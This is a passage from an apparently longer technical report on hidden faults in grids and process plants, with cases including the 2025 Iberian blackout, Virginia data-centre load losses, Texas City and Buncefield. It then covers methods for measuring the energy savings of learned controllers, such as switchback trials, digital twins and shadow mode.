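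Like one that relied on Hornsdale's declared capacity, a learned scheduler that relied on the voltage control plants had promised would schedule too few of them. Its training data should include how much voltage control each plant delivered when the voltage was high, which someone first has to measure.

### The dispute over responsibility

The expert panel left liability to national authorities. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains that the company calculates each day the minimum conventional generation it needs for voltage control, because wind and solar plants respond to their own output rather than to the voltage. On this account, the plan depended on conventional plants controlling the voltage. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank that drew its timeline from Red Eléctrica's report, lists among the main events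 that several conventional plants failed to provide the expected control.

The opposing argument is that the plan included too few stations. Only ten conventional stations were providing voltage support, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. Red Eléctrica had called up another station, but it didn't connect in time. Both explanations can be true, because total support depends on the number of stations and how much each delivers, and both were low.

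Wind and solar plants contributed to the blackout because of how Spanish rules made them operate. Portugal already used such plants to control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected until Spain's collapse reached it. Some commentators instead blamed renewable energy itself, or the lack of heavy spinning generators, whose inertia slows changes in frequency. But *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia.

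Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened cases against both sides in April 2026. Its case against Red Eléctrica covers the scheduling of generation and the instructions sent to power companies, among other matters. González (2026) reported in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that in October the regulator criticised the company's coordination and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power.

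By 3 December the CNMC had calculated its first proposed penalties, which are for minor infringements and carry a maximum of €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports three "very serious" cases, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia and the utility Iberdrola. The regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

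This argument is largely about how much reactive power each plant absorbed and when. Continuously comparing the requested and delivered amounts would have warned the operators beforehand and provided evidence afterwards.

### Data centres that left the American grid

Spain's grid operator knew which plants it was relying on, but grid operators in Virginia discovered that their customers' equipment followed a rule the operators had not known about.

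On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand suddenly disappeared from the grid in the eastern United States. NERC's *Incident Review* traces the loss to two automatic systems, both working as intended.

When a lightning arrester failed and caused a short circuit on a 230 kV transmission line, protection equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, since many short circuits clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit. The area's voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal six times in 82 seconds, for about a twentieth of a second each time.

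The second system was inside the data centres, which switch to batteries or flywheels when the grid voltage drops. After one brief dip, many return to the grid almost immediately. But some owners had added a counter that moved the data centre to its backup supply after three dips within a minute and kept it there until a person reconnected it. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

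The grid remained stable. Frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, while operators removed capacitors to lower the voltage. The data centres' computers kept running, so nothing appeared wrong there. Neither the grid nor the data centres had an alarm for their interaction, and NERC learned about the counter only by talking to the owners after the event.

Ordinary faults were unlikely to reveal this rule, because one or two dips leave the counter below its limit. Years of records could therefore show data centres returning promptly every time. Engineers could have found the rule by asking for the settings or by simulating three successive dips in a model of the equipment. NERC now advises grid operators to require such models from large customers, to consider these losses when configuring automatic reconnection, and to watch for drops in demand that coincide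 with faults.

PJM reports another similar loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a mechanical failure disconnected a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, of 1,099 MW, to disconnect as well. Spain's power stations had disconnected in the same kind of chain reaction.

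The two groups add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM (2026) later put the loss at nearly 3.9 GW. By any of these figures, the loss was more than twice as large as in 2024. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, well within the 30-minute limit.

When the July 2026 event occurred, two years after the first, NERC's reliability standards still did not apply to data centres. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, had ordered the first such standards only six days earlier, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. PJM expects requirements for staying connected through a voltage dip to follow in 2027. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

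A rule like the data centres' counter would be very hard to infer from data. A demand forecaster trained on records with only one or two dips at a time would correctly learn that data centres return to grid power within moments of such dips, but its forecast would be wrong by more than 1,000 MW the first time a third dip occurred. Training it on more records of the same kind would increase its confidence without correcting this error.

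### Texas City

In the two industrial accidents, the operators lost sight of a single number, the level of liquid in a vessel.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower, a tall column that separates hydrocarbons by boiling them. They overfilled the tower, and hot liquid erupted from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

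The tower was about 170 feet tall, but its level instrument covered only a short range near the bottom. It measured how strongly the liquid pushed up on a submerged weight:

upward push = density of liquid × volume of weight under the surface × gravity

At normal levels, a rising liquid covers more of the weight, so the upward push on it increases. Once the liquid covers all of it, the reading depends only on the liquid's density. The operators were heating the tower, and liquid becomes less dense as it warms, so the displayed level slowly fell while the real level rose. Shortly after 1 p.m., the display showed about 8 feet of liquid. Investigators later estimated that the real level was about 158 feet.

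One of the two alarms that should have helped had been on since the night shift filled the tower past the top of the instrument's range, so it could give no further warning. The other, a separate device, never sounded. Investigators concluded that the unit should not have started up with existing faults in the level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*.

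The operators could have noticed the problem from how much liquid entered and left. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* gives the times. Feed resumed at 9:52 a.m. at 20,000 barrels a day, and an outflow of the heavy product registered only at 1 p.m. In those 188 minutes, about 2,600 barrels went in:

20,000 × 188 / 1,440 ≈ 2,600

The whole tower could hold about 3,700 barrels, so this was enough to fill about 70 per cent of it. A program that subtracted outflow from inflow could have raised an alarm within the first hour. The control system had both measurements but displayed them on different screens.

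The instrument was one of several causes of the accident. The CSB blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that the company had placed too close to the unit.

A learned controller would have had no special protection against this fault. A level reading that drifts down towards normal is well within ordinary training data, so a check for unusual inputs would probably accept it. The controller might even have reduced the outflow to bring the level back up. Comparing inflow with outflow works with any kind of controller, as does comparing two thermometers.

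### Buncefield

Nine months later, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. The explosions and fire injured 43 people and caused more than $1.6 billion in damage, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011).

Staff followed the level in Tank 912 on a gauge they used every day. An independent switch was on standby and was meant to stop the flow if the tank became too full. Petrol began flowing into the tank on the evening of 10 December 2005. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the rate as 550 cubic metres an hour. At 3:05 a.m. the displayed level stopped changing. The tank should have been full by 5:20, and petrol began to escape at about 5:37. The first major explosion came just after 6:01, according to BTW Media.

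For two and a half hours, the display showed a constant level while about 1,400 cubic metres of petrol entered the tank. A steady reading is reassuring when a control loop is holding a level constant, but it is a sign of a fault when a tank is being filled. The depot's system had a function that could have detected this. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, operators entered each tank's intended movement so that the software could raise an alarm if the level did not match. Nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night. Ten minutes of filling should have added about 90 cubic metres, so even an alarm that tolerated a discrepancy that large would have left more than two hours to respond.

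The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Staff or the maintenance contractor got it moving again, but nobody established why it kept sticking. None of these episodes caused a spill, so the depot treated the sticking as a nuisance, even though the gauge was failing and the tank had only one other safeguard.

The high-level switch was already useless. It had a test lever, which had to be padlocked in its working position after each test. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for, and left it off. As at Bayswater, a test had disabled the function it was supposed to check. A full proof test that ended with a check of the switch's position would have found the problem on any day before the accident.

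British courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

### Where failures of learned controllers would appear

Failures of learned models in the power industry become public most easily when the model makes forecasts, as with the wildfire forecast that Connecticut's petition cited. Outsiders are much less likely to hear that a learned controller that chooses setpoints or moves valves has degraded, since even its owner may not know.

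Public collections of AI failures have a similar limitation. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on news reports, and journalists rarely hear about a cooling plant that used 10 per cent more electricity than it should have. A lack of entries for learned controllers in power stations and factories would therefore be weak evidence that they are reliable.

Accident investigators could fill part of the gap, but they usually arrive after harm has occurred. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that Europe's grid operators rank incidents on a scale whose highest level, 3, is a blackout. Only levels 2 and 3 lead to an expert panel. In July 2021, Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the European grid for about an hour. The incident reached level 2 because some customers lost power, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental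 Europe* by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators.

### What reporting rules leave out

In North America, NERC's standard EOP-004-4 specifies which events grid operators and other companies must report, normally within about a day. Its main thresholds for operating problems are:

| Event | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled loss of customers' demand in an emergency | 300 MW for 15 minutes, or 200 MW for companies whose peak demand is below 3,000 MW |
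| Loss of generation | 2,000 MW within a minute, or 1,400 MW in Texas |
| Abnormal voltage in an emergency | 10 per cent away from normal for 15 minutes |
| Loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre | Complete loss for 30 minutes |

The last row comes closest to covering a hidden failure. FirstEnergy's alarms were out for almost three times the duration in that row before the operators realised, but the control room still had live data on its screens, so a company today could argue that the loss was not complete. The data centres of July 2024 also fit the table poorly, because their own equipment disconnected them and they never lost power.

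Industrial plants have similar rules. A regulation that the CSB issued in 2020 required American plants to report an accidental release within eight hours if it caused a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million of property damage. Plants would not have had to report a gauge that stuck 14 times without a spill. The European Union's AI Act was written with learned systems in mind, but it too defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

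Such thresholds are reasonable because regulators can't investigate every sticking gauge, and companies might stop looking for faults if each discovery meant an official report. Lowering the thresholds would not solve the problem, because it would only add smaller outages and accidents to the record, and a controller that has lost most of its headroom may not have caused any. To learn about such a controller, a regulator would have to request information on a schedule, such as the latest proof-test results and the difference between what each controller should deliver and what it actually delivers.

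| Incident | Hidden fault | How long it went unnoticed | What revealed it | Check that would have revealed it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Alarm program stopped | About 1.5 hours | Phone calls about lost lines | Regular test alarm |
| | State estimator's automatic runs left off | About 1.5 hours | Staff noticed | Display of time since last solution |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Too little voltage control; protection set too low | Unknown | Rising voltage and blackout | Live comparison of requested and delivered control; review of every unexpected disconnection |
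| US data centres, 2024 | Rule for leaving the grid after three dips | Since installation | Loss of 1,500 MW | Disclosure of settings; simulation of repeated dips |
| Texas City, 2005 | Level reading fell as the tower filled | More than 3 hours | Overflow and explosion | Comparison of inflow and outflow |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Gauge stuck | About 2.5 hours | Overflow and explosion | Alarm for a level that doesn't move during filling |
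| | High-level switch disabled | Unknown | Overflow and explosion | Full proof test |

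## Estimating what would have happened without the controller

Alarms and proof tests can show that equipment has failed, but they don't show how much a working controller contributes. For a learned controller that is meant to save energy, the difference between the counterfactual and the observed outcome is

saving = E₀ − E₁

E₁ is the energy the plant used with the learned controller, and E₀ is the energy it would have used over the same hours with the baseline controller. No meter can record E₀ because when the plant applies one set of setpoints, the power curve for the other set never occurs, as *Simulation and optimal control of heating and cooling systems* (2019) explains.

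Engineers therefore have to estimate E₀, and any error in the estimate changes the calculated saving. If a plant used 90 units and would have used 100 without the controller, the true saving is 10 per cent. An estimate of E₀ that is 5 per cent too high raises the apparent saving to 14 per cent.

### How weather can look like a saving

Suppose a cooling plant's energy use depends on the weather and the controller:

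| | Mild hour | Hot hour |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controller | 100 | 200 |
| AI controller | 85 | 194 |

The baseline ran first, in a period when half the hours were mild, and averaged 150 units an hour. The AI ran later, when 80 per cent of the hours were mild. It averaged 85 units in mild hours and 194 in the others, so its overall average was 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 194 = 106.8 units an hour. Comparing the two overall averages gives a saving of 29 per cent.

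In the later weather, however, the baseline would have averaged 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. The AI saved 13.2 of those 120 units, or 11 per cent. The other 30 units of the apparent saving came from the milder weather, which is a *confounder* because it differed between the periods and affected energy use. Confounding can also hide a saving. If only 20 per cent of the later hours had been mild, the AI would have averaged 172.2 units and appeared to use 15 per cent more than the baseline had in the earlier period, although it used less in both kinds of hour.

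Even the correct figure of 11 per cent applies only to the weather in the period measured. This AI saves 15 per cent in mild hours and 3 per cent in hot ones, so it would save 7 per cent in a period split evenly between mild and hot hours. An owner who saw the saving drop from 11 to 7 per cent would need separate figures for mild and hot hours to tell whether the summer was hotter or the controller was deteriorating.

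### Before-and-after comparison

The most common way to estimate E₀ is to fit a formula to the plant's energy use before the change, then apply it to the weather afterwards. The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol, a widely used standard for energy projects, includes a version called Option C that uses the whole building's meter. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) describes a typical case, with daily readings for a year before the change and a year after. Besides weather, the formula may include other influences; *Low-Cost Energy Meter Calibration Method for Measurement and Verification* (2016) mentions occupancy and production.

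The method assumes that the formula accounts for everything that changed apart from the controller. If a tenant moves out in the month when the AI is installed and the formula doesn't include occupancy, the method attributes the savings from the empty floor to the AI.

A trial in an Indiana house shows the calculation and its weak points. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers that adjusted a heat pump's thermostat. One used reinforcement learning. The other used *model predictive control*, which plans the heating hours ahead with a model of the building. For each controller and for the baseline, the team fitted a line to daily energy use:

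energy = β × (outdoor temperature − x₀)

Here x₀ is the outdoor temperature at which the fitted line reaches zero, about 9.8 °C, and β is the line's slope, the change in energy use per degree. All three lines share the same x₀, so the temperature term cancels and the saving is 1 − β(new)/β(baseline). The slopes were −5.25 kWh per degree for the baseline and −4.14 for reinforcement learning, a saving of about 21 per cent. Predictive control saved about 18 per cent. Each new controller had only 23 usable days, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, at 3 to 38 per cent for reinforcement learning and 4 to 31 per cent for predictive control.

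Much of that saving came from a colder house. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C under the baseline, 19.1 °C under predictive control and 18.3 °C under reinforcement learning, and the occupants reported discomfort three times during the reinforcement-learning trial. When Mulayim and colleagues used the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature instead, the savings shrank to 11 per cent for predictive control and 8 per cent for reinforcement learning. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) had warned about this problem, giving the example of a controller that "saves" energy by switching the heating off at night. Lower energy use counts as better control only if comfort, product quality and safety margins are the same.

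Reinforcement learning was also compared with baseline data from two winters earlier. The baseline and predictive control had alternated in the winter of 2022–23, but reinforcement learning ran in early 2025, so its estimated saving would include the effect of any change to the house or heat pump in between.

### Alternating the two controllers

Switching repeatedly between the controllers avoids most of these problems, because both then face similar weather, tenants and equipment. Statisticians call this a *switchback* experiment. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) cites early dairy studies from 1938 and 1941 that alternated diets for the same cow, because cows differ so much in how much milk they give.

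The main weakness is *carry-over*, the effect of one controller on the period that follows. Suppose an AI would use 90 units a day if it ran every day, and the baseline would use 100. The AI lets the walls warm up, which leaves 4 units of cooling for the next day. If the two alternate daily, the AI starts each of its days in a building that the baseline has fully cooled, so it uses 86 units. The baseline has to remove the heat the AI left and uses 104. The AI then appears to save 17 per cent, when running it every day would save 10 per cent.

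Carry-over can also work against the better controller, if it leaves the plant in good condition for the other one. In either case, analysts can discard the data recorded just after each switch. Hu and Wager assume that carry-over fades exponentially, with at most about e^(−t/m) of it left after a time t, where m is a constant of the system. After two hours, up to about 14 per cent is left if m is one hour, and up to about 92 per cent if m is a day, as it might be for a heavy concrete building.

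They also calculated that if analysts keep all the data, the error shrinks with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes a trial eight times as long. If analysts discard a suitable period, halving the error takes a trial only a little more than four times as long.

Frequent switching balances the weather better but leaves less time for carry-over to fade. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this conflict as central to the design. Engineers who don't know how long carry-over lasts can run a series of preliminary switchbacks to find out, using a method proposed in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020).

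The order of switching matters too. If the controllers alternate daily, each gets every second Monday, which is fair in an office. But in a factory whose shifts rotate every two weeks, each controller would always get the same shifts. Choosing each day's controller at random makes this unlikely. The Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024) describes a random design like this and its trial in a Chicago building. Analysts check the results as they arrive and stop the test when the results meet criteria set in advance.

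*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* compares random switching with the before-and-after method on two years of hourly data from 639 buildings. The energy data were real, but the change to the cooling controls was virtual, so the researchers knew the true saving. Random switching improved accuracy by a median of 74 per cent and typically took 36 weeks instead of 104. It was also much more accurate when something unrelated, such as the building's occupancy, changed during the test. A virtual change can't reveal practical difficulties with switching real equipment.

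### The DeepMind and Trane cooling trial

DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane Technologies used daily alternation to test a learned controller at two sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial in unusual detail. Each site had a chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

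Every five minutes, the learned controller read 50 measurements and chose settings such as each chiller's water temperature and the number of pumps to run. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of up to 100,000 combinations of settings. The controller usually chose a combination with low predicted energy use for which the networks made similar predictions. It had to stay within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the plant's readings. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers ran.

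The baseline was Trane's rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned while preparing the sites, so it was better than the controller in an average plant. The AI and the baseline alternated daily for three months at each site. The team excluded the two hours after every handover, then sorted the remaining hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and building load. They compared the controllers only within each group and weighted the differences by the time spent in each. This is the matched calculation from the mild-and-hot example, with many more groups.

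The AI used 9 per cent less energy than the baseline at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as well. It saved the most in cool weather and at low loads. Luo and colleagues suggest that a controller has fewer choices to make when the equipment runs close to its maximum.

The savings also grew during the trial. The team suggests that more training data, software fixes and autumn weather may have contributed. Because the networks retrained every day, the 9 and 13 per cent are averages over many versions of the controller, and the final version may have performed better than either average.

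The trial's design leaves some doubt about how much the controller would save over a full year. The trial took place between the warm and cool seasons, and Luo and colleagues thought the varied conditions made the results more likely to hold all year. Hu and Wager are more cautious. A switchback run in December measures the effect for that December, and applying it to July requires further assumptions. A site with long, hot summers could save less than the trial suggests.

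Two hours may also be too short for heat stored in walls and floors to settle. The load the team used for matching may depend on the controller too. If the AI supplied warmer water and the building therefore absorbed less cooling, those hours would have moved into a lower-load group.

### What the trial found about sensors, fouling and old data

Chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months and years as scale and dirt build up, then recover as soon as someone cleans them. If an owner cleaned the chillers while installing an AI and compared energy use before and after, the owner would credit the AI with savings that came from the cleaning. Alternating the controllers daily kept the chillers in nearly the same condition for both.

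The temperature sensors drifted as well. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet should read nearly the same as the one in the shared supply pipe, but sometimes the two differed, and recalibration made the readings jump. In one case the chiller's sensor read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the supply sensor, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water at 43 °F in the supply pipe. The learned controller compensated with a setpoint of 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F, the warmest temperature allowed. Making water colder than necessary wastes energy, so part of the saving may have come from working around a bad sensor, and a technician could have obtained that part by recalibrating the sensor.

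The plants' historical data were a poor guide to what different settings would do. The data covered less than a year of operation under fixed rules, and many settings never changed in that time. Networks trained on these data learned to predict energy use from the plant's condition, without using the settings. Their average error was still low because the settings hardly changed.

The team detected this by changing one setting at a time and checking the predicted effect against cooling experts' expectations and past data. For example, running two chillers instead of one should take more energy at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) and less at 800 tons. Selecting better inputs for the networks solved part of the problem. The team eventually trained only on data from days when the AI was in control, although it had about ten times as much baseline data. On those days, the AI made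 an exploratory choice about 5 per cent of the time, or roughly 14 times a day. These choices helped to supply the missing variety.

### Comparison sites

When staff can't switch a plant back and forth, they can compare it with a similar plant elsewhere. Suppose energy use at the AI's plant falls from 100 to 85 units after installation, while a similar plant without AI goes from 100 to 95 over the same months. The second plant's 5-unit drop presumably reflects weather and other shared changes, so the estimated saving from the AI is the remaining 10 units. This assumes that without the AI, both plants would have changed by the same amount.

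Pairs of identical buildings side by side are almost nonexistent outside special test facilities, according to Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*. Two parts of one building are easier to find, but heat flows between them.

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) uses a simulated example to show how misleading it can be to measure savings only in the part of a building under the new controller. An advanced controller heats a quarter of a building during five cold days and lets that quarter become slightly cooler. Its heating cost drops from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of $1.83, or 18 per cent. But heat flows in from the warmer rooms next door and raises their heating cost by $1.21, so the whole building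 saves only $0.62, or 1.5 per cent.

If energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the error has a simple form:

overstatement / true saving = α₁₂/α₁₀

α₁₂ is the heat that flows between the controlled and neighbouring rooms for each degree of difference, and α₁₀ is the same quantity between the controlled rooms and the outdoors. In the example these are 90 and 45 watts per degree, so the overstatement is about twice the true saving. For a room with no outside walls, α₁₀ is zero and the whole saving is an illusion.

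Using the neighbouring rooms as the comparison would make the error worse. Heating costs fell 18 per cent in the controlled part and rose 4 per cent next door, which would look like a saving of 22 per cent. Connected power grids have a similar problem because they share one frequency, so a controller that steadies it in one region also helps the regions without it.

### Replay in a simulator or digital twin

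A *digital twin* is a simulation that engineers match to a particular plant and update with its data. Engineers can run both controllers in it with the same weather and load, including those of the hottest day on record. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) uses a digital twin to compare cooling strategies for a data centre. A learned strategy that adjusted only the air-cooling units used 3.08 per cent less energy than the rule-based baseline, and one that also adjusted the chilled water used 4.09 per cent less.

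Replay assumes that the simulated plant responds to the controller as the real one would. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the best building models often mispredict energy use by 15 per cent or more. How much this error matters depends on what engineers compare.

Suppose the true figures are 100 units for the baseline and 90 for the AI, and the simulator overestimates both by 10 per cent. Comparing the AI's metered 90 with a simulated baseline of 110 gives a saving of 18 per cent. Comparing the two simulated figures, 99 and 110, gives the correct 10 per cent, because the error cancels. This works only if the simulator is wrong by the same percentage for both controllers, and a learned controller may choose settings the plant has rarely used, where the simulator is least reliable.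 Before trusting either comparison, engineers should simulate periods when the baseline was actually running and check the results against the meter.

Analysts can also estimate another controller's performance from past records alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists conditions for treating such an estimate as causal. One is that the records include whatever influenced both the old controller's decisions and the outcome. If operators overrode the controller when they heard a noisy pump, and nobody recorded the noise, analysts could wrongly attribute the pump's poor performance to the operators' settings. The records also need enough examples of the settings that the other controller would choose, which the chiller plants' history lacked.

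### What field trials show in 2025 and 2026

Reported savings vary with the method of comparison. The averages below give longer trials more weight. The figures for homes are mostly savings in energy cost, while those for commercial buildings are savings in energy use.

| Building and area controlled | Baseline | Average saving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole homes | Measured | 15% | Pergantis and colleagues |
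| Whole homes | Simulated | 26% | Pergantis and colleagues |
| Rooms in larger residential buildings | Measured | 36% | Pergantis and colleagues |
| Whole commercial buildings | Measured | 13% | Khabbazi and colleagues |
| Parts of commercial buildings | Measured | 27% | Khabbazi and colleagues |

Different buildings, climates and equipment could explain some of these gaps. But the same pattern would appear if heat flowed between rooms, or if researchers unconsciously tuned a simulated baseline until it looked wasteful, a risk that Khabbazi and colleagues raise. Short trials also reported larger savings. In homes, the average cost saving was 57 per cent in trials shorter than a week and 22 per cent in longer ones, perhaps because the new controller used up heat that the baseline had stored in the walls.

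According to the 2025 review of 104 papers, 71 per cent used methods that could give unreliable estimates of savings. In the rest, bills fell by an average of 16 per cent in homes and 13 per cent in commercial buildings. Only 9 per cent of all the papers gave confidence intervals. Only 14 tested reinforcement learning, so there is less evidence for learned controllers than for predictive control.

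The better evidence, including the 8 per cent from the Indiana house and the 9 and 13 per cent from the chiller plants, suggests that learned controllers save around 10 per cent, far less than the highest reported figures. All of these trials involve heating and cooling, where an hour at the wrong temperature does little harm.

### What trials miss

Trials measure the AI's contribution to everyday operation but provide much weaker evidence about emergencies. If a type of emergency occurs once every five years, a three-month trial has about a 5 per cent chance of including one. If the AI runs on alternate days, the chance that the trial includes an emergency on one of the AI's days is about 2.5 per cent. Engineers therefore have to test the response to such events in simulation or with proof tests.

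Some controllers are too dangerous to switch off. A drone without its stabilizing controller would crash within seconds, and a grid without frequency control could lose power. Engineers can still alternate between two controllers if each can keep the system stable, but this measures only the difference in their performance, not what would happen with no control.

The baseline can also go out of date. A formula fitted to last year's building becomes less accurate as the building changes, so the estimate of E₀ drifts. The old rule-based controller may perform worse too if nobody retunes it after equipment changes. The AI's measured advantage would then grow even if the AI had not improved.

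### Partial withdrawal and small test changes

Running the baseline controller occasionally keeps the comparison up to date. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* considers continuing the random switching at a different ratio after the main test has ended. If the baseline runs on one day in ten and the AI saves 10 per cent, this gives up only a tenth of the saving, or 1 per cent of the energy the baseline would use. The estimate is less precise, because its uncertainty is proportional to √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of days under each controller. For 100 days, a 90:10 split gives an interval about 1.7 times as wide as an even split. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a measurement that stays current.

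Another form of partial withdrawal keeps the AI running but reduces its corrections, say by 20 per cent. Near the best operating point, energy use rises roughly with the square of the distance from that point. Suppose removing the AI completely would raise energy use by 10 units. A 20 per cent reduction would then add only 0.2² × 10 = 0.4 units, and an engineer who multiplied that by five would put the AI's whole contribution at 2 units instead of 10. Trying a 40 per cent reduction as well would show that the increase isn't proportional, since it would quadruple to 1.6 units rather than double.

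Partial withdrawal can be dangerous in a system that is unstable without control. Suppose a deviation grows by 5 per cent at each step on its own, and the controller removes 15 percentage points, leaving 90 per cent of the deviation's previous size. If engineers halve the correction, 97.5 per cent remains and the deviation still shrinks, though slowly. If they cut the correction by 70 per cent, 100.5 per cent remains and the deviation grows. They would get little warning of this from the mild results of the smaller cut.

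Small test changes suit such systems better, because the controller stays at full strength. The small setpoint changes that make a plant's data more informative also let engineers estimate P, the plant's response in the earlier equation y = Pu + d. With y measured from the target, rearranging the equation then gives the disturbance at any other time:

d = y − Pu

If P is 1, the command is −9.8 and the output is 0.2 degrees above its target, the disturbance is 10 degrees. With the actuator in neutral, the output would have been 10 degrees off, so the controller corrected 9.8 degrees. This method estimates the contribution of control itself, which alternating between two controllers can't do.

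The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of P. An error of 20 per cent in P would change the calculated disturbance by about 2 degrees, and a response measured with small nudges may not apply to large movements. For an unstable system, d is only the external disturbance, and without control the deviation would keep growing beyond it. Engineers can repeat the test every month to see whether P is falling.

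## Shadow mode and what it cannot test

Alternating trials put a new controller in charge of a real plant. Engineers who don't yet trust it can begin with shadow mode, in which the controller receives live data and computes commands that never reach the equipment. Shadow trials work well for finding broken data feeds and plainly wrong commands. They can't show how the plant would respond to the new controller, and few last long enough to include a rare event.

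### How a shadow trial works

At each control step, perhaps every five minutes in a cooling plant, the trial software goes through the same cycle:

1. It copies the live sensor readings to the new controller without delaying the baseline controller's own readings.
2. The new controller computes a command.
3. The software blocks that command. The safest method is to give the new controller no permission to write to the plant's control system, so that a programming error can't let a command through.
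4. The software records the blocked command beside the one the baseline actually sent, with the readings and the time.

Engineers then review the disagreements. At five-minute steps, a controller that agrees with the baseline 95 per cent of the time still disagrees about 14 times a day, or 1,300 times in 90 days. Engineers can group these cases by weather, load and equipment, and inspect the largest disagreements in each group.

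A learned controller that always agreed with the baseline would save nothing, so a disagreement between them isn't necessarily an error. It makes more sense to require that the controller's commands stay within the plant's limits, arrive on time and remain sensible when a sensor fails. For example, Luo and colleagues explain that the controller in the DeepMind and Trane trial had to decide within a minute of receiving fresh readings. A shadow trial can fully test whether a controller meets that deadline.

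Ali and colleagues list several weaknesses in their hotel cooling controller, which has run only in shadow mode. A corrupt sensor reading once passed the range check and distorted a forecast. The exported data lacked the fans' status, and the controller had never trained on one type of cooling unit. No guest felt the effects, because the existing system was still moving the valves. For the same reason, any saving will remain unconfirmed until the team runs a metered live pilot.

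The log can also understate disagreements. If the software applies the hotel's limit of 10 percentage points per step from the valve's real position, the blocked command is always within 10 points of that position, even if the network's unrestricted output would open the valve fully. The software should therefore log the unrestricted output too.

### The Texas grid's trial in 2025

One of the best-documented recent trials on a power grid tested a conventional optimisation program, ERCOT's Real-Time Co-optimization plus Batteries. Until December 2025, ERCOT assigned reserves to power stations a day ahead and then dispatched energy every five minutes. The new program chooses energy and reserves together every five minutes.

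ERCOT's *RTC+B Market trials begin May 5, 2025* (2025) sets out the plan for the trials. Companies spent May and June connecting their systems. From July they sent offers and live data to the new program, which calculated schedules that nobody followed. Each company had to show separately that some of its units could respond to the new signals.

ERCOT then gave the new program control of the whole grid for two hours on 11 September. According to *Real-Time Co-optimization Update* (Mereness, 2025), the program dispatched power stations and batteries successfully and controlled the frequency with signals every four seconds. ERCOT still wanted to adjust the frequency control and retest some problems, so it scheduled another two-hour test for 30 October (*Live production two-hour test for RTC+B closed-loop frequency control*, ERCOT, 2025).

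The summer's shadow operation could not have shown how to tune the frequency control. The recorded frequencies reflected the old system's commands, so nobody could see how the grid would respond to the new system's commands.

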